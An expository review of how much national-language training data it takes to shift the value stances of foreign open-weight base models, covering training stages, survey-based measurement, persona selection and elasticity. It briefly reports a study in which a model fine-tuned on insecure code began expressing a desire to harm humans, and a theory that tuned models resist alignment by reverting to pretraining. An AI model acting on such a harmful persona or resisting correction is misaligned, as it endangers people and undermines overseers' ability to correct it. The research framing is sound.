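# How much local data it takes to shift the value defaults of a foreign base model

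## Two ways of adding local data to a foreign model

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly English, and then trains it to answer requests. Some developers publish the finished weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download such an open-weight model and train it further. Many governments now take a model from Meta, Google, Mistral or Alibaba, train it on text in the national language and release the result as a national model, or pay an institute to do so. The extra training usually improves the model's command of the language. It is far less clear whether it also changes the values the model expresses, and how much local text that would take.

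Governments want their own AI models partly so that the models reflect national values. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in Bangkok. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, the declaration treats ownership of AI models as necessary for them to reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values". The Center for a New American Security in Washington keeps an index of such government-backed projects, and its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists culture and norms as one motive alongside security, economic gain and independence from American and Chinese suppliers.

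As of June 2026 the index holds 184 projects, of which about 63 develop or adapt a model. Twenty-five of these have an identified base, in most cases a foreign open-weight model, and 14 of the 25 use Meta's Llama. CNAS counts another 21 as built from scratch, and the rest have disclosed no base. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), by the same CNAS team, puts the from-scratch share at about 40 percent rather than a third. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) breaks down the index's January data by model family, and one project may use several bases. Of the 36 uses it counts, 14 are of Llama, 7 of Mistral's models, 6 of Google's Gemma and 5 of Alibaba's Qwen. By the middle of the year, projects in five countries, including Singapore, had used Qwen.

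### From a foreign base to a national model

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this route as far more cost-efficient than training from scratch, though they do not recommend any one option over the others. They say a government inherits the general abilities of a global model and injects "local knowledge, norms, and constraints". This assumes that the model takes in norms along with knowledge, which is more plausible for some steps of the training than for others.

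The process starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. Given the first half of a newspaper column, it writes a likely second half.

Continued pretraining resumes an existing model's next-token training on new plain text, usually billions of tokens from sources such as newspapers, university theses, web pages and old books. Nobody marks any answer as right, so any values the model picks up at this step come from what the texts happen to express. A model that sees only the new language tends to lose what it knew before, so developers usually mix in the kind of text it was originally trained on. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) extended an English model to ten other languages and used this familiar material for one block in four of the training data. The paper also reports that an earlier version of SEA-LION, the Southeast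 Asian family of models from the state-funded programme AI Singapore, used a mixture of 200 billion tokens, of which 110 billion were in regional languages, 50 billion in English and 40 billion in computer code.

Instruction tuning trains a model to answer requests using examples of requests paired with good answers, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of pairs. A developer can add a stance directly by writing answers that take it. A developer short of computing power can use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. These matrices typically amount to less than one percent of the model's parameters.

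Preference optimization usually comes last. The model trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one of them marked as better, and learns to produce the better kind more often and the worse kind less often. This step gives a developer the most explicit way to rank one stance above another, but it is also the step for which small languages have the least material. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how the team behind one SEA-LION version made its better and worse answers from the conversations it had already used for instruction tuning.

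Few projects run the whole sequence of continued pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning. Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, built the Slovene model GaMS3-12B from Google's Gemma 3 with three stages of continued pretraining and two of instruction tuning. They lacked Slovene preference data, so they replaced the preference step with a second round of instruction tuning on chat examples. They also cite Gervásio, a Portuguese model whose makers instruction-tuned it for the language but skipped continued pretraining. AI Singapore has tried both routes. It used continued pretraining and instruction tuning for its 32-billion-parameter model of 2025, but adapted *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* (2025), a smaller model that also handles images, to the region with about 9 million instruction pairs.

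Continued pretraining and instruction tuning are harder to compare than their labels suggest, because developers often put instruction data into continued pretraining. For *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), developers used a corpus of up to 150 billion tokens, deliberately choosing regional instruction data, reasoning problems, code and translated sentence pairs over ordinary web text. Vreš and colleagues also added translated instruction examples to their last pretraining stage. The continued pretraining of such models therefore includes a good deal of the kind of data used in instruction tuning.

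The other habit, which matters more for values, is to use "local" instruction data that is local only in its language. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes a model for which AI Singapore used some 7.3 million pairs in the second round of instruction tuning. About 5 million of them were generated in Southeast Asian languages by Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The team had also started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant and which still counts as a "base" model in CNAS's sense. At the end, the team merged its own weights with Meta's to limit forgetting. If a model made this way keeps the stances of an American assistant, that is poor evidence that local data cannot shift them, since local people wrote rather little of the instruction data.

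### What counts as a value default

A model's value default on a question is the stance it takes when the prompt names no country, culture or character for it to play. For example, the question might be whether a grown woman should have her parents' blessing before she marries.

A model's value defaults are distinct from its knowledge of a culture and its ability to play a role. A model shows knowledge when it correctly reports what most Indonesians think about parental blessing, and it shows role-playing ability when it replies convincingly as a Javanese village elder on request. It could do both perfectly and still answer like a liberal Californian when asked the plain question. That answer reflects its defaults, which are what most users get because they don't mention a nationality when they ask a question.

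This is why the usual reports of success are weak evidence that a model's value defaults have shifted. Vreš and colleagues believe continued pretraining is essential for adapting a model to Slovene culture, but they evaluated GaMS3-12B on Slovene benchmarks, translation and users' votes between rival answers. The larger model in *SEA-LION-v4.8* rose from 49.30 to 63.44 on SEA-HELM, a regional test suite, with gains on cultural tasks as well as on reasoning and language. These are gains in ability, which can occur without any change in value defaults.

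A question in Slovene is a borderline case because the language strongly suggests a country even when the question doesn't name one. A model's answers may express one stance in Slovene and another in English. Such a model has a default for each language, and both are worth knowing.

Researchers measure how far training moved a default against a target, usually a population's answers to the same questions. The share of the gap closed is the fraction of the distance between the model's answers and the population's that training removed. If d₀ is the distance before training and d₁ the distance after it, the share is (d₀ − d₁) / d₀. A model that starts at a distance of 0.40 and ends at 0.30 has closed a quarter of the gap. If it ends at 0.50, the share is negative because training moved the model's answers further from the population's.

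### The arithmetic of the two doses

Dose here means the amount of local training data, measured in examples, in tokens, or as a share of the base model's pretraining tokens. A typical small dose is 5,000 instruction examples, or 1.5 million tokens at 300 tokens per example.

Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, is a convenient example of the large dose. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), the developer's own description of the model, reports about 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining. TechNode, a technology news site, reports that the base model was trained on 36 trillion. The added text is therefore 0.28 percent of the base model's training data, and about 67,000 times the small dose.

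The table compares these with other quantities, at an assumed 300 tokens per instruction example. The last column compares every quantity with Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, although GaMS3-12B has a different base.

| Training data | Tokens | Multiple of the small dose | Share of 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 instruction examples | 1.5 million | 1 | 0.000004% |
| 200,000 examples (GaMS3-12B) | 60 million | 40 | 0.0002% |
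| 8 million pairs (Qwen-SEA-LION-v4) | 2.4 billion | 1,600 | 0.007% |
| All authentic Slovene text | 40 billion | 27,000 | 0.11% |
| Continued pretraining of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | 100 billion | 67,000 | 0.28% |

Well-funded national projects use more than a few thousand question-and-answer examples. Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, in the third row, was trained on some 8 million question-and-answer pairs as well as plain text. At the assumed length per pair, the amounts of the two kinds of data differ by a factor of about 42. The ratio of 67,000 comes from comparing a cheap laboratory experiment with a state-funded training run. Within one released model, the two kinds of training are much closer in size, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them caused which change.

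The Slovene row shows that the amount of national text a small country can supply is limited. Vreš and colleagues estimate that the available corpora of authentic Slovene come to around 40 billion tokens, against the 30 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 4. Even if it used all of this text, a Slovene project could not match Singapore's 100 billion tokens. GaMS3-12B did get 140 billion, but only by adding English, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian text and machine-translating English material, including Wikipedia, into Slovene. A translated encyclopedia teaches a model the language well enough, but it presumably also brings its authors' outlook. If shifting a default took, say, 200 billion tokens of national text, Slovenia could never reach that threshold with its own writing.

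Singapore's 100 billion tokens also have to be divided among seven languages, including Burmese and Vietnamese. An even split would give each language about 14 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of the base model's pretraining data. There is no reason to think Burmese and Filipino texts shift a model's values in the same direction.

Tokens are a rough unit. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that the new base model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION's tokenizer. A billion tokens of Khmer may therefore hold only a fifth as much text as before. A token count also leaves out how often the model sees each text and how strongly each training step adjusts the weights. The local text's 0.28 percent share may also understate its influence, because the model sees it after the other 36 trillion tokens, and later training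 may well count for more than earlier training.

### What is in dispute

If tuning has little to teach a base model, a small set of examples should be enough to turn it into a good assistant. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues call this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it only which style and format to use with people. They collected 1,000 requests with answers, varied in subject but uniform in style. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) records that the model they tuned on these examples was the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA.

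Later work has narrowed the claim. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned several base models on up to 10,000 examples and classified their mistakes. Format stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They also tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the LIMA set, and it solved 14.7 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 46.5 percent for the same model tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet a language model judge preferred the LIMA version's answers 84 percent of the time. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis as a claim about information, that a very short program is enough to get high performance from a pretrained model on many hard tasks. For some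 tasks they needed no more than 151 kilobytes. Both groups tested skills such as mathematics and instruction following, not values. It is an open question whether a stance on parental blessing behaves like format, which 100 examples can fix, or like reasoning, which keeps changing as the data grow. A model could also pick up the manner of a local speaker without changing the substance of its answers, as the LIMA version did with mathematics.

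The second dispute is about what changed inside a model whose default moved. One possibility is persona selection, a term from the theory of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The model plays a different character by default, but the set of characters it learned in pretraining stays the same. On this reading, the foreign base model already contained a passable Slovene character, learned from what Slovenes had written online, and the local data made that character the default. The other possibility is value rewriting, a change that extends beyond the default character. It holds across languages and topics and survives later training, and the old default is no longer the easier one to restore. This last condition distinguishes the two most sharply because of a further claim, called elasticity, that a tuned model tends to return to its pretraining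 distribution when trained further. A merely selected character should give way quickly under such training, while rewritten values should persist. If continued pretraining can rewrite values at all, there should be some volume of text below which a national model returns to its foreign default and above which it does not.

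## How a shift in value defaults is measured

To measure how far a given amount of local data moved a model's value defaults, researchers need a set of questions, a way of turning the model's output into answers, and a population's answers to compare them with. Many studies use the World Values Survey (WVS) because it supplies both the questions and the population's answers. Social scientists have run it in waves since 1981, asking people about religion, family, work, politics and morals. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, had 94,728 participants in 64 countries or territories and 290 questions that went to everyone. Researchers often condense the results into the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which uses ten questions to place each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from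 survival to self-expression.

### Survey questions, free answers and dilemmas

In the survey, an interviewer asks a question and records a number, often on a scale from 1 to 10. The simplest way to test a model is to ask it the same question and request a number. Some questions need changing because a model has no income or health to report. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) left out the personal questions, changed "your life" to "human life" in others, and ended up with 143 questions.

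A base model can't be relied on to answer questions, so it needs a different test. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences in 13 languages. They compared the probabilities a model gave to opposite words for the blank, such as "important" and "unimportant". The models' answers differed between languages, but those differences matched the survey results only weakly.

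Because few users ask a chatbot for a number between 1 and 10, other researchers let the model write freely and classify the stance of its answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) takes its test set from a collection of 8,100 value-laden prompts by people in 75 countries. It defines the model's value on a topic as the probability of each stance in its answers, and repeats the test during training to measure how far and how fast the stances drift. This method is the closest to what users see. But unless researchers also ask a population the same open questions, they can measure only how the model's stances move, not how far they are from the population's.

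Dilemmas are a compromise between the two. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, don't ask how important religion is. They describe a company that is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support the policy (option A) or oppose it (option B). They ignore the text the model would write and look only at the raw scores it gives to the tokens "A" and "B". If z₁ is the score of the option at the secular or self-expressive end and z₀ that of the other option, the result is

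P = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

If a model scores two options 2 and 1, a softmax gives the first option a probability P of 0.73. Measuring P detects shifts that recording only the model's choice would miss, since a model can pick the same option before and after training while P falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

Dang and colleagues used dilemmas because direct survey questions worked badly. A small Llama model refused to answer up to 30 percent of them, and 40 percent of a Qwen model's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. To check whether the dilemmas measure the same thing as the survey, the researchers gave both to 65 Vietnamese respondents. People's survey answers were significantly related to their dilemma choices for six of the ten values, but there is no such evidence for the other four.

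### From answers to a share of the gap closed

If most people in a country answer 1 on a four-point question, a model that answers 2 is closer to them than a model that answers 4. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. To compute it, one takes the running total of each distribution from the first answer onwards and sums the absolute differences between the two totals at each answer.

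In an invented example, the population's answers are spread (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) over the four options, so the running totals are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Before tuning, the model's answers are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), with running totals of 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1. The differences between the two sets of totals are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which add up to a distance of 1.0. After tuning, the model's answers are (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), and the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for a distance of 0.4. Tuning has closed 60 percent of the gap. Many studies divide the distance by the length of the scale, here three steps, which doesn't change the 60 percent figure.

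The table adds three more invented models that the tuning might have produced. The last column gives the share one would report from the mean answers alone.

| Answers | Distribution | Mean | Distance | Share closed | Share by means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 2.5 | 0 | | |
| Model before tuning | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.0 | | |
| Model after tuning | (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 2.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
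| Only the middle options | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 100% |
| Always the second option | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.9 | 10% | 50% |
| Random answers | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.5 | 0.1 | 90% | 100% |

The model that only ever picks a middle option has the same mean as the population, but it never expresses either of the two extreme views, though 40 percent of the population hold one or the other. Its answers have about a quarter of the population's variance, and they vary less than they did before tuning. A mean can also make a mix of opposite answers look moderate. An earlier study, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), found that two Russian models gave individualist answers in some situations and collectivist ones in others.

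The bottom row is more worrying because the Wasserstein distance fails there too. Whenever a population is divided, a model that answers at random will look well aligned with it. Zhao and colleagues found this in practice when they tested two models with 7 billion parameters, and both did worse than a baseline that spread its answers evenly. A shift towards a population is therefore only convincing if the shifted model scores better than random answers would.

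The measured shift also depends on the choice of distance. Some studies use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a population answers 1, a model that always answers 2 and one that always answers 10 get the same score. Libovický compared this divergence with the squared distance from the population's average answers. The two correlated strongly for a Mistral model (0.83) but only weakly for Llama 3 (0.28).

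All these measures treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický therefore also compared these correlations. The Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as one Western country's are to another's. But its correlations were at a distance of 1.62 from the American ones, while no two of the human populations were more than 0.95 apart. The model's answers were correlated far more strongly than real people's.

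### How far the answers can be trusted

Models are sensitive to wording that should be irrelevant. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models the ten questions of the cultural map under 30 system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), some neutral in tone, some friendly and some combative. Changing the tone alone moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved a small Qwen model by only 0.11. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the noise from rewording and random sampling was larger than the spread between the models' average answers.

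This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that a model "is" near Sweden. It matters less when comparing a model before and after training, provided both measurements use the same prompts, because an error common to both cancels out. Didenko and colleagues offer some support for this in a study that put 224 dilemmas to 20 models and varied the topic and the role the model had to play. The average share of secular or emancipative choices rose from 0.57 when the model acted for a user to 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour. The models kept roughly the same order, although some in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. However, tuning can change how a model reacts to a role or a tone, in which case the error doesn't cancel.

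The order of the options is another source of error. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92 percent of the time. The test by Didenko and colleagues is vulnerable to this bias because they kept the order fixed, and 129 of the 141 items whose direction they could identify had the secular or emancipative option second. If tuning made a model slightly more likely to choose the second option, the model would appear to have become more liberal. The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in both orders, as in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025).

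Models also tend to agree with any statement they are given. Meyer and colleagues, whose work the GYROval paper reviews, gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 instruction-tuned models. People who agree with a set of statements usually disagree with the reversed versions, so the correlations between the two were negative for people (−0.69 to −0.82), but they were positive for the models (+0.61 to +0.81). If instruction tuning only made a model more likely to agree, researchers could easily mistake that for a change in its values.

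The result also depends on decoding, the rule for picking each next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, as chatbots normally do. When Libovický had the Mistral model reason before answering, its squared distance from American averages was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. For comparison, Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart on the same measure. Greedy decoding also gives only one answer per question, and in the table above no single answer can get closer to the population than 0.9. Libovický found that stable results require about 100 samples per question, or several hundred for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten.

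Researchers disagree about how forcing a choice affects a model's answers. In the literature that Didenko and colleagues review, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that forced answers become closer to random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects grow stronger when models may answer freely. In STONIC, a test that asks for the same values in several formats, the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04, which is close to zero. Scoring by token probabilities has a related weakness. According to earlier work discussed in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), the most probable first token often doesn't match the answer the model gives when it can write freely. A shift that shows up only in forced choices may therefore not appear in the responses users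 see.

Refusals can distort the comparison too. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer Nguyen and Ahmad's questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. If tuning removes such refusals and the researcher drops unanswered questions, the scores before and after tuning are based on different questions.

### Why the prompt must not name a country

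A prompt that names a country does not test a model's value default. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four large models in seven languages. When they asked GPT-5.4 how someone from a given country would answer, the average distance from that country's answers fell 21 percent, from 0.343 to 0.270, without any training. The model already contained rough information about what people in countries such as Jordan and India think. If a study tests its tuned model with such a prompt, better information about the country will look like a change in values.

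Tests of value defaults often open with "You are an average human being", but even this prompt assigns the model a persona. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses a stricter protocol, which poses European survey questions without a system prompt and repeats each one 20 times.

Asking in the local language is a much weaker cue than naming the country, but it still changes the answers. Wedgwood and colleagues found that switching from English to another language shifted answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. For three of the four models, the shift moved answers slightly further, on average, from those of the people who speak the language. A study should therefore test a tuned model in both the local language and English, which also helps distinguish persona selection from value rewriting.

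Translation also introduces errors. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) defers other languages because machine translation might alter the meaning of delicate survey items. Libovický had native speakers correct the machine translations against the survey's official versions, which takes more work but solves most of the problem.

### Training on the test

Survey data can also be used for training, since they state what a population thinks in a form that is easy to turn into examples. But a model trained on survey answers and tested on similar questions can improve by learning how to fill in the survey. Zhao and colleagues turned the WVS into over 20 million examples and divided them into training and test sets by participant, so the same questions appear in both. This split is reasonable for predicting how a person of a certain age and country will answer, but it would be far too easy as a test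 of values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) is an extreme case, a fine-tuning study built around a single survey item on religion.

Splitting the questions themselves is better but may not be enough. Dang and colleagues kept half of their 600 dilemmas for testing, but a single model had written all 600 from one template, with the same ten values and the same three settings. A model that has learned from survey data to rate God's importance 9 out of 10 may still advise an employee to skip Friday prayers for a meeting, as it did before. To detect this, a study has to test on topics absent from the training data, preferably in another format, such as free answers after training on multiple choice.

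### What makes two doses comparable

Suppose one team closes 60 percent of a gap of 0.05 with 5,000 examples, and another closes 20 percent of a gap of 0.30 with 10 billion tokens. The first team closed a larger share but moved its model only half as far (0.03 versus 0.06), and rewording the prompt could erase that shift. A study should therefore report the distance from the target population before and after training, as well as the share of the gap closed. It should also specify the distance measure, target population, questions, exact prompt, languages and number of samples, and report how much results vary across rewordings and option orders and the refusal rate before and after training.

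A study should also report the number of training examples, their length in tokens, the number of passes over them, who wrote them, whether training used LoRA, and whether it started from a true base model. A true base model may answer survey questions almost at random at first, so learning to answer them at all will change its score, whatever values the training data contain. The best safeguard is to train a control model from the same starting point on an equal amount of text without local values. Only the difference between the two models can be attributed to the local values.

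## What theories of fine-tuning predict about the amount of data

Three accounts of fine-tuning make different predictions about how the effect of local data changes with its amount. If training selects a character that the model already knows, the value default should barely move at first, shift over a fairly narrow range of data amounts and then level off. If tuned models are elastic, meaning they tend to revert to their pretrained behavior, the effect of local data should be more fragile than that of the original pretraining, by a factor that shrinks steadily as the amount of local data grows. If values respond to data as school mathematics scores do, each doubling of the data should bring a small further shift. Researchers developed these accounts to explain personality, safety and test scores, so applying them to national values is an extrapolation.

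### Persona selection

According to Marks and colleagues, a base model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because it can't predict a text well without some model of the person who wrote it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. In their shorter summary, they place these refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas".

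*Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay on the theory, describes the result of fine-tuning as a distribution over possible Assistants, and the conversation so far affects which one the user gets. Contradictory training signals could widen this distribution, so that the model plays noticeably different characters in different contexts. The essay's example is human raters who disagree, but a dataset that mixes Burmese, Filipino and Vietnamese answers might have the same effect.

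Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request, including in ways the example doesn't mention. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as a person in the 19th century might. By the same logic, training on Slovene answers about cooking and school could shift a model's stance on parental blessing if people who write such answers tend to share a stance on it.

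The effect of a training example depends on the request as well as the answer. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm humans. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because the model was then just following instructions. A national project could easily make the mistake of writing training prompts that ask how a Slovene would answer. The request would then already explain the local stance, so the answers would hardly be evidence about the Assistant's own views, and the default should barely move however many examples the project collects.

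Plain text can also change the Assistant if it describes the Assistant. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. National newspapers contain little about how AI assistants behave, so the theory gives no strong reason to expect that continued pretraining on them will shift the default directly. But the characters come from pretraining, so more of it could add a local character or improve a poor one, which instruction tuning could then select.

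Evidence from inside models mostly supports the theory. Interpretability researchers break a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to particular concepts. They find that most features of a base model still work after it has become an assistant. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 percent of the features were specific to the trained assistant. Persona vectors, which are internal directions that correspond to traits such as flattery, also seem to account for personality changes, whether a prompt or training caused them.

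The strictest version of the theory treats fine-tuning only as conditioning. The model predicts text as before, but on the assumption that a certain character is speaking. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model continued the message with the preferred outcome 88 percent of the time and the harmful one 1 percent of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore spread to text in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues also cite Donoway and colleagues, whose small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

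A model can also switch characters without any of the characters changing. Marks and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that is trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, and does so by switching from a character whose knowledge runs to 2025 to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. A national model might likewise play a local character in Slovene and the old foreign one in English.

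The theory doesn't settle how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, or whether the theory will still hold as developers do more training after pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect that a very large amount of this training could teach a model things that don't fit into any character, but they did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025.

In the comments on the LessWrong post by Marks and colleagues, a reader objected that the theory explains results only after the fact. The reader argued that supporters could also have counted it as a success if the model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, because careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do. One of the authors replied that the code in the experiment looked egregious or malicious, and that the bird names are much harder to explain away, which the reader largely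 conceded. The objection is more serious for values, because nobody knows in advance how strongly a given answer about family life points to a Slovene character.

### A toy calculation

A small calculation shows what kind of dose curve persona selection implies. It is only a toy, with invented numbers. Suppose a base model can play two characters, its usual foreign assistant and a local one, and the local one starts at odds of 1 to 999. Each training example is r times as likely to come from the local character as from the foreign one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the local character after n examples are

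odds = (1/999) × rⁿ

The odds become even after n = ln 999 / ln r examples. If r is 1.01, so that each example is 1 percent more typical of the local character, this takes about 694 examples. If r is 1.05, it takes about 142. The table shows the probability of the local character at several doses, and the last column repeats the calculation with better starting odds.

| Training examples | r = 1.01, from 1 to 999 | r = 1.05, from 1 to 999 | r = 1.01, from 1 to 99 |
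|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 12% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 95% | 7% |
| 500 | 13% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

In the second column, the probability climbs from 10 to 90 percent between about 473 and 915 examples. A study that tried only 100 and 1,000 examples would find almost no effect with 100 and a nearly complete change with 1,000. Greedy decoding could make the change look even more abrupt, because the most probable answer can flip as soon as the probability passes 50 percent. Both characters are still exactly what they were before training, so an abrupt change at some number of examples can result from selection between them and is not by itself evidence that training rewrote the model's values.

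The amount of data needed depends less on the starting odds than on how typical the examples are of the local character. From odds of 1 to 999,999, the local character would need about 1,388 examples, only twice as many as a character a thousand times more common. Examples with an r of 1, such as translated arithmetic problems, have no effect, and an example with an r of 0.99 almost exactly cancels one with an r of 1.01. This is a concern for national models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 generated most of the second-round instruction data for one SEA-LION model. If their answers are even slightly more typical of a foreign assistant than of a local one, adding more of them moves the default away from the local character.

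Continued pretraining could change the starting odds. If it raised them to 1 to 99, as in the last column, the model would reach even odds after 462 examples instead of 694. That reduction is useful, but a project could get the same result far more cheaply by writing the additional 232 examples.

If the local character is absent from pretraining, its odds start at zero, and no number of examples will select it. Odds of exactly zero are unlikely for any nation with a presence on the web, but the model may have learned only a caricature, and training will then select that. Suppose the model's answers start 0.40 away from the population's, and the caricature's answers are 0.25 away. Selecting the caricature closes 37.5 percent of the gap, and closing more would require training that improves the character itself.

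The toy model also ignores the timing of the data and treats every example as independent evidence. In practice, after a writer's first hundred answers on family life, the next nine hundred add little. Another reader of the post by Marks and colleagues points out that fine-tuning usually gives each new document more weight than a pretraining document had, unless developers mix old text back in. Many national projects do this during continued pretraining, which may make the training less effective at shifting the default.

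A third reader suggests an experiment that could replace the invented numbers with measured ones. Researchers would train a model on documents about two imaginary assistants, John and Sam, who both like the beach but have different favourite sports. They would then train the model to like the beach, and count how many more documents about John than about Sam it needs to reliably like John's sport too.

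### Elasticity

Elasticity concerns what happens to a new default after it arises, whereas persona selection concerns how it arises. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a tuned model tends to return to its pretraining distribution because it was trained on much more data in pretraining than in tuning. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing data. The better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits it needs to encode it. For example, a token needs 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability is 1/8.

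The compression rate γ is the length of the encoded data divided by its original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalized compression rate:

normalized rate = log M − γ

M is the number of endpoints in a tree of the dataset's possible token sequences, cut off at the depth the model can represent. In the proof, γ is in effect the average code length for an endpoint. With eight endpoints, a code that treats them as equally likely uses 3 bits for each. A model that uses only 2 bits on average has a normalized rate of 3 − 2 = 1.

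Their theorem is about three datasets that a model compresses together. In the case of a national model, D₁ would be the pretraining text, D₂ the local data and D₃ some later training on other material. Let k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|, where the bars denote volume, and let g₁ and g₂ be the normalized rates for D₁ and D₂. If k is far above 1 and l far below 1, then

dg₂/dl = Θ(k × dg₁/dl), with both derivatives above zero

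The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As later training increases, the model's fit to the local data changes roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force F stretches both springs, and the softer one stretches further. The volume of a dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness. The stretch corresponds to the change in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution and that of the dataset:

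F ∝ |D| × ΔKL

Here k is the volume of pretraining data divided by the volume of local data. With 36 trillion pretraining tokens, k is 24 million for 5,000 instruction examples (1.5 million tokens) and 360 for 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Both values are far above 1, so the effects of either kind of local training should be much more fragile than those of the foreign pretraining. Doubling the local data halves k, so the theorem implies a gradient with no threshold. Slovenia's 40 billion tokens would give a k of 900, and k would fall to 1 only if a country had 36 trillion tokens of its own. Ji and colleagues leave the question of how much data elasticity requires to future work.

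In the formulas of the proof, each token of later training changes the fit to the local data by about the same amount at either dose. The large dose has a lower k only because the fit to the pretraining text changes more at that dose. Later training therefore does not erode the small dose 67,000 times as fast as the large one, although the spring relation would imply that if the force were the same in both cases.

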